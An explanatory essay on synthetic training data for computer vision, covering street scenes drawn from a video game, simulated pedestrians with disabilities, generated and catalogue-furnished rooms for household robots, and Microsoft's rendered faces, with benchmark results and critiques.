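In 2017, Tobin's team varied colours and lights so that the network would ignore them. Dong and colleagues instead varied where the object was and what went wrong, so that the policy would learn to respond. They also criticise older randomisation methods for needing expertise and tedious trial and error to set the ranges.

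The largest gain for the weaker model, ACT, came from real data. Adding the 35 human demonstrations to the full simulated set raised its score from 25% to 80%. Training on the demonstrations alone gave 60%.

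## Street scenes from a video game

A street contains too many kinds of objects, in too many arrangements, for a small research team to build by hand. In 2016 two groups took their training images from Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game in which players drive and walk around a fictional version of southern California. Games of this kind typically cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Communications of the ACM's *Gaming Machine Learning*, but anyone can buy a copy cheaply. This one included more than 250 vehicle models and thousands of pedestrians. The researchers also inherited the developers' choices about how to represent the world, which were meant to entertain players.

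### Recovering labels from the graphics card

Most of this work is on semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Tracing the outlines by hand took about 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a small set of frames from driving videos, and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, a larger set of German street photographs. The game's source code is secret, so researchers couldn't get the labels directly from the game as they would in an ordinary simulator.

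Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, got the labels by intercepting the game's commands to the graphics card. To draw a scene, a game sends the card meshes (3D shapes), textures (images that cover the shapes) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks). The team used these as follows:

1. A program posing as the graphics library recorded the commands for every 40th frame.
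2. It computed a key from the content of each mesh, texture and shader, so that it could recognise the same one after the game restarted.
3. It drew each frame a second time, and instead of a colour it wrote into each pixel the identity of the mesh, texture and shader used there.
4. It grouped pixels with the same combination into patches. A patch almost always belongs to a single type of object.
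5. A person chose a class and clicked on a patch, and the program copied the label to every patch with the same combination in all the other images.

The program also looked for regularities. If people had labelled a mesh as a car often enough, it labelled every other patch with that mesh as a car too. It found 2,295 such rules, and as a result 98.7% of the frames were already more than 90% labelled when the annotator reached them.

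The team labelled 24,966 images in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, and covered 98.3% of the pixels. At the speed of CamVid or Cityscapes, the same job would have taken one person at least 12 years. *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset* (2018) replaced the game's surface textures with solid colours, one for each of 37 classes. After people had assigned the colours once, the game could draw any number of label images.

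### What the game images added

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union. For each class, it counts the pixels that the model marks correctly ($TP$), those it marks wrongly ($FP$) and those it misses ($FN$):

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

If a car covers 100 pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 67%. Averaging the scores over all classes gives a rare class as much weight as the road.

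Richter's team trained a network on batches of four real and four game images, then finished with real images alone. These are the results on CamVid, which has 367 training images:

| Share of real images used | Game images | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 65.0 |
| 25% | Yes | 63.9 |
| 33% | Yes | 65.2 |
| 50% | Yes | 66.5 |
| 100% | Yes | 68.9 |

A network trained on game images and a third of the real images did as well as one trained on all the real images alone. But game images were a poor replacement for real ones. A network trained only on game images appears to have scored just 43.6.

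On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car in Karlsruhe, adding the game images raised the mean score across eleven classes from 59.0 to 61.6. Nearly all classes changed by only a few points, but pedestrians rose from 1.0 to 29.7. The average of the other ten classes fell very slightly, and cyclists dropped from 27.9 to 22.6. The most likely explanation is that the KITTI training set, with only 100 images, contained too few pedestrians to learn from and the game images supplied them. The test set had only 46 images, so the score for any one class is unreliable, but a rise of almost 29 points is large enough to take seriously.

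Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, asked how many game images it takes to match real ones as training data. The task was to draw a box around each car, and they needed no human labelling. The game keeps a rough box around every object near the player, and the team tightened these boxes using the depth and object type that the game stores for each pixel. They could also capture the same scene several times by pausing the game and changing the weather.

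They trained the same detector on three sets of game images and on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, then tested it on 7,481 KITTI photographs. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there:

| Training images | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 game | 0.554 | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| 50,000 game | 0.686 | 0.501 | 0.393 |
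| 200,000 game | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.421 |
| 2,975 real | 0.625 | 0.427 | 0.357 |

The break-even point was therefore between 10,000 and 50,000 game images, or roughly 3 to 17 for each real one. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues think a model learns less from each game image because lighting, colour and texture vary less in the game than in the real world. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 images helped only with the harder cars, which are small or partly hidden.

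The comparison may slightly favour the game images. The team made the training boxes for the real images by enclosing Cityscapes' rough outlines, and the test counted a detection only if it overlapped closely with the true box, so imprecise training boxes could have lowered their score. But Cityscapes and KITTI both come from Germany and show similar cars and roads, which should have favoured the real images.

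### How a street looks and what is on it

A simulated street can differ from a real one in two ways. The appearance gap concerns how the renderer draws a given car, including its paint, its reflections and the noise in the image. The content gap concerns what stands where, and how often. The chance of seeing a particular image can be written as

$$p(\text{image})=\sum_{\text{scene}}p(\text{scene})\,p(\text{image}\mid\text{scene}).$$

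The appearance gap is a difference in the last factor, and the perception gap formula measures only this difference. The content gap is a difference in $p(\text{scene})$, and more realistic rendering can't close it.

Some content gaps are deliberate. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues simulated a road junction in Eindhoven to test vehicle detectors. They placed eight cars for every truck, and left out buses because their real videos showed very few. This made the simulated and real images easier to compare, but the simulated junction can't be used to test whether a detector would miss a bus.

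A content gap can sometimes help. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues mapped where cars appeared in the training images and found them spread over a much wider area in the game than in Cityscapes. They believe this helped their detector, because it had to recognise cars in more positions, but they didn't test the idea separately.

### Trees in the sky

Several groups tried to close the appearance gap by training a second network to make game images look like photographs. This network usually learned to fool a discriminator, a network trained to tell the altered images from real ones. The method works well if the game images and photographs differ only in appearance, but Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, showed that they also differ in layout. The top of a game image is usually sky, while in Cityscapes it is much more often trees. Many Cityscapes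 photographs also include the star badge on the bonnet of the camera car.

A discriminator can exploit these differences. Suppose that leaves fill the top of 60% of the photographs and 15% of the game images (these numbers are invented). If the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, the probability that an image with leaves at the top is real is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.15}=0.80.$$

Painting leaves into the sky therefore makes the discriminator more likely to classify a game image as real, even though it makes the scene absurd. Earlier methods did this, and some also painted star badges at the bottom of the image. The added leaves are a problem for training data because the game's label for those pixels is still "sky", so a network trained on the altered image would learn to label leaves as sky.

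Richter and colleagues reduced the problem by changing what the discriminator compares. They cut the images into small patches, each about 7% of the picture, compared with 30 to 50% in earlier methods. Then they paired game patches with photographic patches of similar content, so that the discriminator mostly compared trees with trees and roads with roads. They also gave the image-altering network the game's data on shapes, materials and lighting, and penalised it for changing the structure of the scene. The network stopped adding trees to the sky and badges to the bonnet. In 50,000 paired comparisons, paid online workers found the results more realistic than those of every competing method.

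The same mismatch had distorted the Kernel Inception Distance, a standard measure of realism that compares high-level features of two image collections. A method can get an excellent score by ignoring the game image and returning a photograph from Cityscapes. Lower scores are better, and the 2021 method scored 10.95, only slightly ahead of the 12.30 of Cycada, an older method that painted in star badges. The difference was clearer when the team compared only patches with matching content. At one of the higher levels of detail they measured, the 2021 method scored 3.61 and Cycada scored 6.38.

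Even the improved method changed some content, covering the game's dry hills in greenery like Germany's. It was less convincing with things that are rare in the photographs, such as pedestrians close to the camera. The experiments measured how real the images looked but didn't test whether a network learned more from them.

### What large pretrained models changed

Later work has surpassed all of these scores, mainly by training better models on the same game images. In the 2010s, researchers usually started with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Newer methods start with much larger models such as DINOv2, which learned from a huge number of unlabeled images, or CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, Rein, which adapts a large pretrained model by training relatively few parameters.

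Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, surveyed more than 40 methods that learn from synthetic streets and face real ones they have never seen. The best average over three real test sets was 48.0 for ResNet-101, a standard older network that had started from ImageNet, and 68.3 for a method built on DINOv2. Two papers from 2026 report slightly higher averages: *RecycleLoRA* (2026), and Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*. Bai and colleagues keep both CLIP and DINOv2 fixed and train only the parts that combine their outputs and assign the classes. The table gives mean IoU on real streets:

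| Method | Labelled training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with ResNet-101 | Game | 48.5 | 46.1 | 49.4 |
| Rein, 2023 | Game | 66.4 | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| *RecycleLoRA*, March 2026 | Game | 73.0 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, October 2026 | Game | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, October 2026 | Real (Cityscapes) | not applicable | 67.6 | 78.5 |

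The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because they use the same method and differ only in the labelled images. Real photographs gave 5.1 points more on BDD100K and 6.5 more on Mapillary, although Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images and the game set has almost 25,000. Training on the game images still gives worse results, but the difference is now much smaller than the 20 points that came with the larger pretrained models. These figures don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from appearance and how much from content.

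Only the street labels used to train such a model now come from the game, so it is also misleading to describe the model as trained only on game images. Schwonberg and Gottschalk explain that older methods tried to learn general features from the synthetic images, whereas newer ones mainly use them to adapt knowledge the model already has from the web. Tobin's block detectors did not need such prior knowledge. Schwonberg and Gottschalk also object to the many older methods that borrowed colours and textures from real photographs during training. In their view, this is practical but avoids the actual problem of coping with reality without having seen it.

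The choice of simulated world still matters with the new models. One of them, tqdm, averaged 66.1 after training on the game and 55.1 after training on SYNTHIA, a set of synthetic street images made for research. SYNTHIA is smaller, with cruder rendering and different camera angles, so several design choices could explain the gap. The comparison is also approximate, because the averages cover 19 classes for the game and 16 for SYNTHIA.

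### Who is on the street

The 19 classes include people on foot and riders, but not wheelchairs or canes. Wheelchair users take up very few of the pixels in a typical street image, so a model could miss all of them and its score would hardly change.

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, had a similar omission. Version 0.9.10 offered 28 pedestrian models (22 adults and six children) but did not support people with disabilities. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that large collections of real images left them out too. It also describes an incident at the University of Pittsburgh in 2019, when a delivery robot waiting to cross a road blocked the ramp to the pavement. A student in a wheelchair reported having to wait in moving traffic. The operator paused the robots within days of their launch.

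Zhang's team at Boston University added 28 models of wheelchairs and white canes to CARLA and could attach them to any of its existing pedestrians. They adjusted the pedestrians' movements by hand so that cane users tapped or swept the ground ahead of them. They recorded 40 hours of simulated travel through five towns in six combinations of weather and daylight, with cameras around a car and at two heights on the pavement. This gave 72,000 labelled images containing 224,951 pedestrians. The team also chose how often wheelchairs and canes appeared. About 8% of the pedestrians used wheelchairs and 11% used canes.

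To test on footage of real people, the researchers labelled 383 images from 80 suitable videos they found online. The images showed 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

The first tests took place inside the simulator. The detector, Mask R-CNN, finds each object and outlines it. Scores are again average precision, here from 0 to 100. A version trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, scored 30.2 for ordinary pedestrians but 8.9 for wheelchair users. Further training on the simulated images raised these scores to 62.8 and 31.3. Wheelchair users remained much harder to detect, even with thousands of examples.

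The designs in the asset library also mattered. When the detector learned wheelchair users as a separate class, it scored 38.0 on them in towns it hadn't seen, but only 26.0 when the wheelchair and cane designs were also new to it. Unfamiliar weather made much less difference.

On the real images, the results were mixed:

| Training | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users | Wheelchairs | Canes |
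|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 | not a class | not a class |
| COCO, then simulated images | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| COCO, then real images | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 33.7 | 0.7 |
| COCO, then both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 | 36.1 | 1.8 |

Further training on simulated images alone made the detector much worse at finding every kind of pedestrian, including those it could find before. When the team added the simulated images to real ones, the scores for wheelchairs and their users rose by about two points, while the score for cane users fell by about two. With so few real images, differences of this size could be due to chance. The detector could barely detect the cane itself in any of the tests, even though the simulated set contained 25,575 cane users. It also confused wheelchairs with bicycles.

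Still, X-World makes a good case for simulation. People who collect street images have to wait for a wheelchair user to pass the camera, and even a deliberate internet search found only 264. The simulator produced 18,803, with exact outlines, without recording anyone's face or putting anyone in danger. It can also stage a near-collision at night, which would be too dangerous with real pedestrians. Other researchers have done similar work. *Simulation Framework for Testing Autonomous Vehicles in a School for the Blind* describes tests in CARLA of how a car could avoid blind and visually impaired pedestrians, whom most research on autonomous vehicle safety ignores. *DiverSim* is an open-source simulator made to generate a wider range of pedestrians.

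Once somebody notices that a group is missing, it is therefore easier to add to a simulator than to a collection of photographs. In Zhang's experiments, however, the detector also needed real images to recognise that group on a real street. The detector predates DINOv2, and a large pretrained model might learn more from the same simulated wheelchairs, but the 19-class benchmarks can't show whether it does.

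## Furnished rooms for household robots

A robot that clears tables or vacuums bedrooms has to recognise furniture and judge where surfaces are. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained vision systems for such robots on simulated rooms, which means deciding what a home contains and how tidy it is. Two datasets from Imperial College London's Dyson Robotics Laboratory, which the appliance company Dyson supports, show very different homes. The rooms in SceneNet RGB-D are full of randomly scattered objects from free online collections, while professional designers furnished those in InteriorNet from a commercial catalogue.

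### Objects dropped into empty rooms

McCormac, Handa and colleagues (2017), in *SceneNet RGB-D*, rendered 5 million training images of about 16,000 room arrangements. Each image comes with a depth value for every pixel, which is the "D" in the name. The team had 57 layouts of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and offices, and a program furnished them over and over again:

1. It chose how crowded the room would be, with 0.1 to 0.5 large objects per square metre and 0.5 to 3 objects less than 40 cm tall.
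2. It drew a category for each object, using the frequencies in SUN RGB-D, a collection of real indoor photographs. A bathroom was therefore more likely to get a sink than a microwave.
3. It picked one of ShapeNet's 3D models for that category, each with the same probability.
4. It released the objects at random positions and ran a physics engine for 60 simulated seconds, until they settled. Every object weighed 10 kg. The team put the centre of gravity below the object's base, because otherwise very few objects landed upright.
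5. It chose random surface textures and lights, then moved a camera through the room for five simulated minutes and saved one image per second.

A bedroom of 20 square metres would get between 2 and 10 large objects and between 10 and 60 small ones. The layout is consistent with gravity, but it is not how a person would arrange a bedroom. McCormac and colleagues call the arrangements chaotic and suggest that unpredictable rooms might stop a network from overfitting. They leave open whether random rooms are better for training than designed ones.

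They did test whether the images were useful. They took a network that assigns one of 13 classes to every pixel and gave it three different starts: random values, training on ImageNet's photographs, or training on the simulated rooms. Then they trained each version further on real photographs, either 795 from a set called NYUv2 or about 5,000 from SUN RGB-D. They also tried a version of the network that receives depth as well as colour. The scores are mean IoU on real photographs:

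| First training | NYUv2 | SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 33.7 | 40.3 |
| Simulated rooms | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| None, with depth | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Simulated rooms, with depth | 48.2 | 49.8 |

Training on the simulated rooms gave better results than training on ImageNet on both sets of real photographs, but the two differed in more than whether the images were simulated. ImageNet has about a million photographs with one label each, for things such as cats and dogs. The simulated set had five times as many images, all of them indoors, with a label for every pixel. ImageNet training also supplied starting values for only half of the network, and the other half started at random. So the experiment shows that a large set of relevant, fully labelled images can be more useful than a set of general photographs, even when the rooms are absurd. The advantage was smaller on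 SUN RGB-D, which has more real photographs to learn from, at 3.5 points compared with 8.1 on NYUv2.

The effect also varied between objects. On SUN RGB-D, the network that started with simulated rooms correctly labelled more of the pixels belonging to tables (60.1% compared with 51.9%) and windows (69.0% compared with 59.2%), but fewer of those belonging to books (29.0% compared with 42.2%) and sofas (51.6% compared with 59.2%).

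### Rooms from a furniture catalogue

*InteriorNet* (Li, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) argues that the random approach has several weaknesses. The quality of ShapeNet's models varies, and many have no real-world size, so software has to guess, for example, how tall a chair should be. The team therefore worked with Kujiale, a company in Hangzhou whose online software lets people furnish a floor plan by dragging products into it.

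Kujiale had 1,042,632 furniture models from 42 manufacturers, each with the exact dimensions of the real product. Since October 2014, its 1,078 professional designers had worked with customers to create 22,652,123 layouts with these models, ranging from studio flats to apartments with 42 rooms. Li and colleagues write that most of these layouts had guided the decoration of real homes. They rendered about 20 million images from some 1.7 million of the layouts.

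A designer's plan shows a home before anyone has lived in it, so the team added what they call "daily life noise". People first marked every object as movable (mugs, chairs, shoes) or unmovable (beds, fridges, bookshelves). The program then selected between 5% and 45% of a home's movable objects and pushed each in a random horizontal direction, with an acceleration of 0.5 to 2 m/s². After ten seconds, most had moved less than two metres. Each object had its own mass, from 50 grams to 43 kg, and its own friction value. This is a clear improvement on SceneNet RGB-D, which gave every object a mass of 10 kg.

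Pushing objects around can leave a chair in an awkward place but can't put laundry on it. Li and colleagues say they made random changes because they had no data on how real rooms change, and they suggest learning the changes from data in future.

The InteriorNet paper evaluated its rendered videos by running existing programs on them that track a camera and map its surroundings. In one sample room, the error in the camera's estimated path was 4.3 cm with the original arrangement, 3.5 cm with different lighting and 5.2 cm with displaced objects. This shows that the videos are usable and that some are harder than others, but the paper didn't test whether InteriorNet helps a system in a real room.

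### Niquille's critique

*On flatpack furniture and .zip folders*, an essay by the designer Simone Niquille for the Canadian Centre for Architecture, examines both datasets. It begins with IKEA, which put its first computer-generated product, a chair called Bertil, into its printed catalogue in 2006 without readers noticing. IKEA has since built a digital library of about 37,000 products, along with "life-assets" such as bananas, cats and plants that make a rendered room look lived in. Other retailers have built similar libraries. These libraries were made for marketing, and Niquille argues that computer vision researchers are now using them to teach machines what a home is.

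Her best-known example comes from the "chair" category in SceneNet RGB-D. Alongside ordinary chairs with four legs and a back, she found an electric chair, a wheelchair and a gynaecologist's chair, but many of the ways people sit in different cultures were missing.

These two faults have very different effects on training. For a room of type $r$, the probability that the program's next object is a particular model $m$ from category $k$ is

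$$P(m\mid r)=P(k\mid r)\times\frac{1}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of models in that category. The photographs in SUN RGB-D determine how often chairs appear, and the library determines which chairs they are. Suppose that one living-room object in ten is a chair, and that the library has 1,000 chairs, one of them electric (both numbers are invented). The program then places an electric chair once in every 10,000 objects. This is far too often for a living room, but probably too rare to do much harm. A kind of seat that the library lacks has a probability of zero, however many rooms the program furnishes.

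The wheelchair in the library might be useful for training a street detector, but if it is labeled as a chair, a household robot might learn to treat it like any other chair and push it out of the way to vacuum.

InteriorNet's catalogue reduced the risk of such oddities, but Niquille thinks something valuable was lost too. She says most of SceneNet RGB-D's models came from an online warehouse for users of the drawing program SketchUp, where hobbyists and small studios share their work as well as companies. The dataset's rooms therefore happened to contain furniture that people had designed for friends and family. The switch to Kujiale removed these "wonderful, wonky creations people made for one another". She also finds "daily life noise" a thin idea of life that leaves out notes on a door, a mouldy yogurt in the fridge and a nap somewhere other than the bed.

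Niquille argues more broadly that no single definition of home holds everywhere. When James Dyson announced his donation to Imperial College, he spoke of "machines that see and think in the way that we do", and Niquille asks whom he meant by "we". She doesn't think a more varied dataset would settle the matter, since it may only reflect the world for which engineers are building the robots. She also asks what problem a domestic robot solves, and suggests it may continue an old habit of handing care and cleaning to others for little pay and keeping the work out of sight.

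This is mainly a claim about culture. Even if a vacuum cleaner trained on InteriorNet cleaned every home perfectly, Niquille could still object that InteriorNet defines homes by the products in them. Li and colleagues' description of the dataset supports her, since its homes are floor plans filled with goods from 42 manufacturers.

But her essay gives too much weight to the asset libraries and too little to the photographs that researchers use for testing. One set of these photographs, NYUv2, has only 1,449 labelled images. InteriorNet sorted its million furniture models into NYUv2's 40 classes, and SceneNet RGB-D used NYUv2 to measure success. Someone who added a hundred new kinds of seat to either library would still have to fit them into the existing classes, and might see no change in the score.

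### Do the rooms affect performance?

Niquille hints that a system trained on one kind of home performs worse in others when she asks whose lives domestic robots will exclude, but she doesn't measure this. Experiments can test at least parts of the claim.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Physically-Based Rendering for Indoor Scene Understanding Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a room's lighting and appearance affect what a network learns. They used 45,622 homes from a design program for amateurs. One task was to estimate, for each pixel, which way the surface there faces, which a robot needs to know before it puts down a cup. They trained the same network on different images and measured its average error on real photographs from NYUv2:

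| Training images | Error in degrees |
|---|---|
| Furniture with no room around it | 48.8 |
| Realistic rendering, daylight only | 49.3 |
| Simple rendering, three artificial beams of light | 34.0 |
| Simple rendering, room lamps | 33.1 |
| Realistic rendering, daylight and room lamps | 27.9 |
| Real photographs | 27.3 |
| Simple rendering with lamps, then real photographs | 23.4 |
| Realistic rendering with both, then real photographs | 21.7 |

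Physically based rendering computes how light travels through the room, including soft shadows and light that bounces off walls. It made simulated images almost as useful as the real ones when the room had the right lights, but it gave much worse results than the simple renderer when the lamps were off.

The benefit depended on the task. For labelling pixels with 40 classes, the mean IoU after training on real photographs was 31.7 without simulated images, 32.8 with simply rendered ones and 33.2 with realistic ones. Realistic rendering therefore added only 0.4 points over simple rendering. Shading depends directly on the angle of a surface, which may explain why realism mattered so much more in the first task.

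To make the images realistic, Zhang and colleagues made walls white by default and removed all people and plants, since the available models looked unconvincing. They placed the camera about 1.5 metres above the floor, which is roughly a person's eye level and far higher than a camera on a robot vacuum cleaner. The rooms were also sparse, with an average of 11.48 objects in each simulated image compared with 24.20 in each NYUv2 photograph, according to the supplement to the 2017 version of the paper.

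Finally, they kept only the 568,793 of 779,342 images whose colours and distances resembled those in NYUv2. This reduced the error from 28.8 to 27.9 degrees. It is a sensible way to improve a score on NYUv2, but it discards rooms unlike those in the test, so the effect on other kinds of home is unknown.

None of this shows that the cultural range of a library matters. The simulated wheelchairs in the previous section provide more direct evidence for the mechanism, since the detector did much worse on designs it hadn't seen. In 2019, De Vries and colleagues also found that object-recognition systems did worse on photographs of household items from poorer countries than on items from richer ones. This seemed to be mainly because the same item looked different, as with dish soap, or was in an unexpected place, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. A library of 3D models can lack both kinds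 of variety. But the systems in that study had learned from photographs, and they predate the large pretrained models that improved results so much on street scenes.

A direct test would put robots into different kinds of real homes, and it would need more than one training library. Let $J_h(\pi_\ell)$ be the success rate, in homes of kind $h$, of a robot trained on library $\ell$. The cost of using the wrong library is

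$$J_h(\pi_h)-J_h(\pi_\ell).$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot trained on catalogue flats succeeds 80% of the time in such flats and 50% of the time in homes where people sit on the floor. If a robot trained on homes with floor seating succeeds 55% of the time in those homes, the library accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point drop, and the other 25 come from those homes being harder. The SceneNet RGB-D, InteriorNet and Zhang papers contain no such comparison, so they don't show how much performance a robot loses when its training library doesn't match its home.

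### Ways to widen the range

Engineers have a practical reply to Niquille, which is to make or collect more kinds of rooms. ProcTHOR and Infinigen Indoors, for example, generate rooms from rules, so a builder can change the rules and get new layouts. Other datasets consist of scans of real buildings, with whatever their occupants left lying around. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HABI-12K*, compare many of these collections. The following are among the larger or more recent ones:

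| Dataset | Source | Scenes | Shops, offices or public rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D, 2017 | Real scans | 90 buildings | Some |
| ScanNet, 2017 | Real scans | 1,513 | Yes |
| InternScenes, 2025 | Mixed | 39,870 | No |
| InteriorGS, 2026 | Synthetic | 1,000 | Yes |
| Realsee3D, 2026 | 9,000 synthetic, 1,000 real | 10,000 | No |
| HABI-12K, 2026 | Mainly professional designs | 12,081 | Yes |

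The number of scenes is a poor measure of their variety. Wu and colleagues point out that a program can arrange a limited stock of furniture in endless ways while repeating the same shapes and styles. The homes that Zhang's team used contained over 5 million objects but only 2,644 different models, so each model appeared about 1,900 times on average. Even when a program generates the furniture too, the variety is limited to what that program can produce.

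Scans avoid this problem, but they cover only buildings that someone could scan and surfaces that the scanner could capture. They are also less useful for teaching robots to handle objects. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain in *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* that a robot can practise on a simulated object, such as the drawer in the first section, only if it has physical properties and working joints as well as a shape. A scan of a cupboard captures the outside of the doors but not the hinges. Commercial models often lack some of these features too, and Ye and colleagues list the shortage of physical data among the field's main bottlenecks. The work of adding them favours objects that many customers will use, so the unusual chair on a hobbyist's page will probably be among the last to become usable.

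Professional designs have their own habits. Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues (2021), in *Hypersim* (no relation to the robot experiments called HyperSim), rendered 461 interiors by commercial artists. They describe many of the scenes as "highly staged", with realistic clutter in one part and nothing at all in another. To avoid pointing the camera at the empty parts, their program gave each possible view a score,

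$$v=t^{\alpha}p^{\beta},$$

where $t$ is the number of triangles in view, $p$ is the share of the picture that isn't empty, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each one counts. Artists build chairs, sofas and lamps from many small triangles and walls from a few big ones, so the score favours views of furniture. It is a clever shortcut that needs no labels. It also means that a sleeping mat made from a dozen triangles would hardly raise a view's score, even in a room where it was the most important object.

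Wu and colleagues built HABI-12K in 2026, largely to cover interiors other than homes. Only 38.5% of its scenes are residential, and most of the others are commercial and public interiors such as hotels, restaurants, offices and shops. It has 12 healthcare scenes, which is very few for training robots to work in clinics. AI agents found faults in the imported scenes, such as dark corners or missing geometry, and proposed repairs, which ordinary programs then carried out and checked.

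Many of the original designs showed a single room, so the team joined some of them into houses. The program lined up doorways and favoured compact plans connected through living and dining spaces, like those of many modern flats. This rule exists only to make the plans work, but it would make a house with rooms around a courtyard less likely.

Tests on HABI-12K suggest that the type of interior affects how well current models perform, but the effect is hard to isolate. Wu and colleagues tested how accurately nine models could work out where the camera had been from sets of rendered images. The best model, VGGT-Ω, made errors 2.7 times as large in non-residential spaces as in homes, and for another model, DA3, the ratio was 3.7. However, VGGT-Ω's errors were also about four times as large in the most spread-out fifth of the image sets as in the most compact fifth, so the size of the spaces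 may explain much of the difference between homes and other interiors.

The 15 main categories in HABI-12K describe what a room is for. Its comparison with other datasets covers features such as depth, camera motion and the number of rooms, but has no column for country, income or way of living. A builder who wanted a wider cultural range couldn't use the comparison to choose between datasets.

### What became of Kujiale's library

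The catalogue behind InteriorNet now belongs to Manycore Tech, Kujiale's parent company, which sells training data and began trading in Hong Kong in April 2026. Co-founder Victor Huang told Gordon (2026), in *Manycore, the first of the Hangzhou ‘Little Dragons’ to go public*, that the company had almost 500 million 3D assets "from the real world". InteriorNet used about a million furniture models, though the two counts may not cover the same things. Huang doubts that video alone can teach an AI system the rules of the physical world, and he considers the 3D library Manycore's main advantage.

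Since 2024, the SpatialVerse service has offered simulated scenes to companies that train robots. Its partners include the robot makers Agibot and Galbot, according to KrASIA's *Manycore steps up spatial intelligence push as AI product revenue jumps 177%*. SpatialVerse is still a small business, with orders of 6.8 million yuan compared with revenue of 405 million for the whole company, as reported in Manycore Tech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Nearly all of that revenue came from design software subscriptions, so the library still grows mainly to serve people who furnish rooms, as Niquille described.

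Those people are mostly in China. The mainland accounted for 91% of Manycore's revenue in the first half of 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to what is in the library, but it suggests that the typical home there is a recently decorated Chinese flat rather than the IKEA living room that opens Niquille's essay. The company also sells the software abroad, which gives it a reason to broaden its range. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on the listing, notes in *Manycore Tech HK$1.2 billion IPO* that the overseas version, Coohom, supports 18 languages and has separate model libraries for different regions. Whether robot companies get to train on those regional libraries would depend on which homes they intend to sell to.

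The way people make layouts is changing too. In 2018, Li and colleagues credited the layouts to more than a thousand professional designers. Since March 2025, Kujiale's customers have been able to describe what they want and get an AI-generated design within minutes. TechNode's *Chinese spatial-intelligence firm Manycore launches Lux3D and starts world-model testing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company also began testing a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will look or change. If AI-generated designs enter the library in large numbers, robots will increasingly train in rooms that a model generated from earlier rooms in the same library.

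## Rendered faces of people who do not exist

Photographs of faces are plentiful, but the people in them may not have agreed to their use in training AI, and someone has to trace the features of each face by hand. Researchers at Microsoft therefore built a program that renders faces, and in 2021 they released Face Synthetics, a set of 100,000 labelled images. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) reported that networks trained on these images did about as well on real photographs as networks trained on real ones. The networks locate the parts of a face but don't identify the person. Social scientists have since used this and related Microsoft work to debate how synthetic data affects the idea of accurate data.

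### Assembling a face

Every face starts from a template, a mesh of 7,667 points in the shape of an average face with a neutral expression. The program moves the points by adding two sets of displacements:

$$V(\beta,\psi)=\bar T+\sum_i \beta_i S_i+\sum_j \psi_j E_j.$$

$\bar T$ holds the positions of the template's points. Each $S_i$ is one way people's faces differ, such as a wider jaw, and $\beta_i$ sets how strongly this face shows it. Each $E_j$ is a change of expression, such as a raised eyebrow, and $\psi_j$ sets its strength. The program then turns the head, neck and eyes.

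An artist made the expression movements. The team learned the differences between people from 3D scans of 511 volunteers, after removing hair and noise by hand. They fitted a normal distribution to the 511 sets of $\beta$ values, and the program draws each new face from it at random. This distribution has a single peak, so faces close to the average of the scanned people come up often and unusual ones rarely. The volunteers covered a wide range of self-reported ages, genders and ethnicities, but the program does not sample those categories evenly.

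The rest comes from libraries:

- Expression: about 27,000 expressions estimated from photographs with hand-marked points, plus an artist's animation of movements that such points miss, such as puffed cheeks.
- Skin: 200 sets of detailed textures taken from the scans, with optional make-up.
- Hair: 512 hairstyles, 162 eyebrows, 142 beards and 42 sets of eyelashes, all built from individual strands.
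- Clothing: 30 outfits, 36 items of headwear, 11 of eyewear and 7 that cover the face.
- Light and background: 448 images of different environments.

The program draws from each library independently, so the probability of a complete face is a simple product:

$$p(\text{face})=p(\beta)\,p(\psi)\,p(\text{skin})\,p(\text{hair})\,p(\text{clothes})\,p(\text{light}).$$

The hair library alone allows almost 495 million combinations, but they all reuse the same parts, as the furnished rooms do. *Poplar* (2026), which describes a newer way of making images of people, notes the same limit for rendered people.

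Independent draws also remove correlations that exist in the population, because any skin or beard can go on any face shape. If half the faces looked feminine and 40% of all faces got a beard (both numbers are invented), a fifth of the images would show a feminine face with a beard. Wood and colleagues list such faces among the limitations they planned to fix, although they also call them "unusual (but not impossible)".

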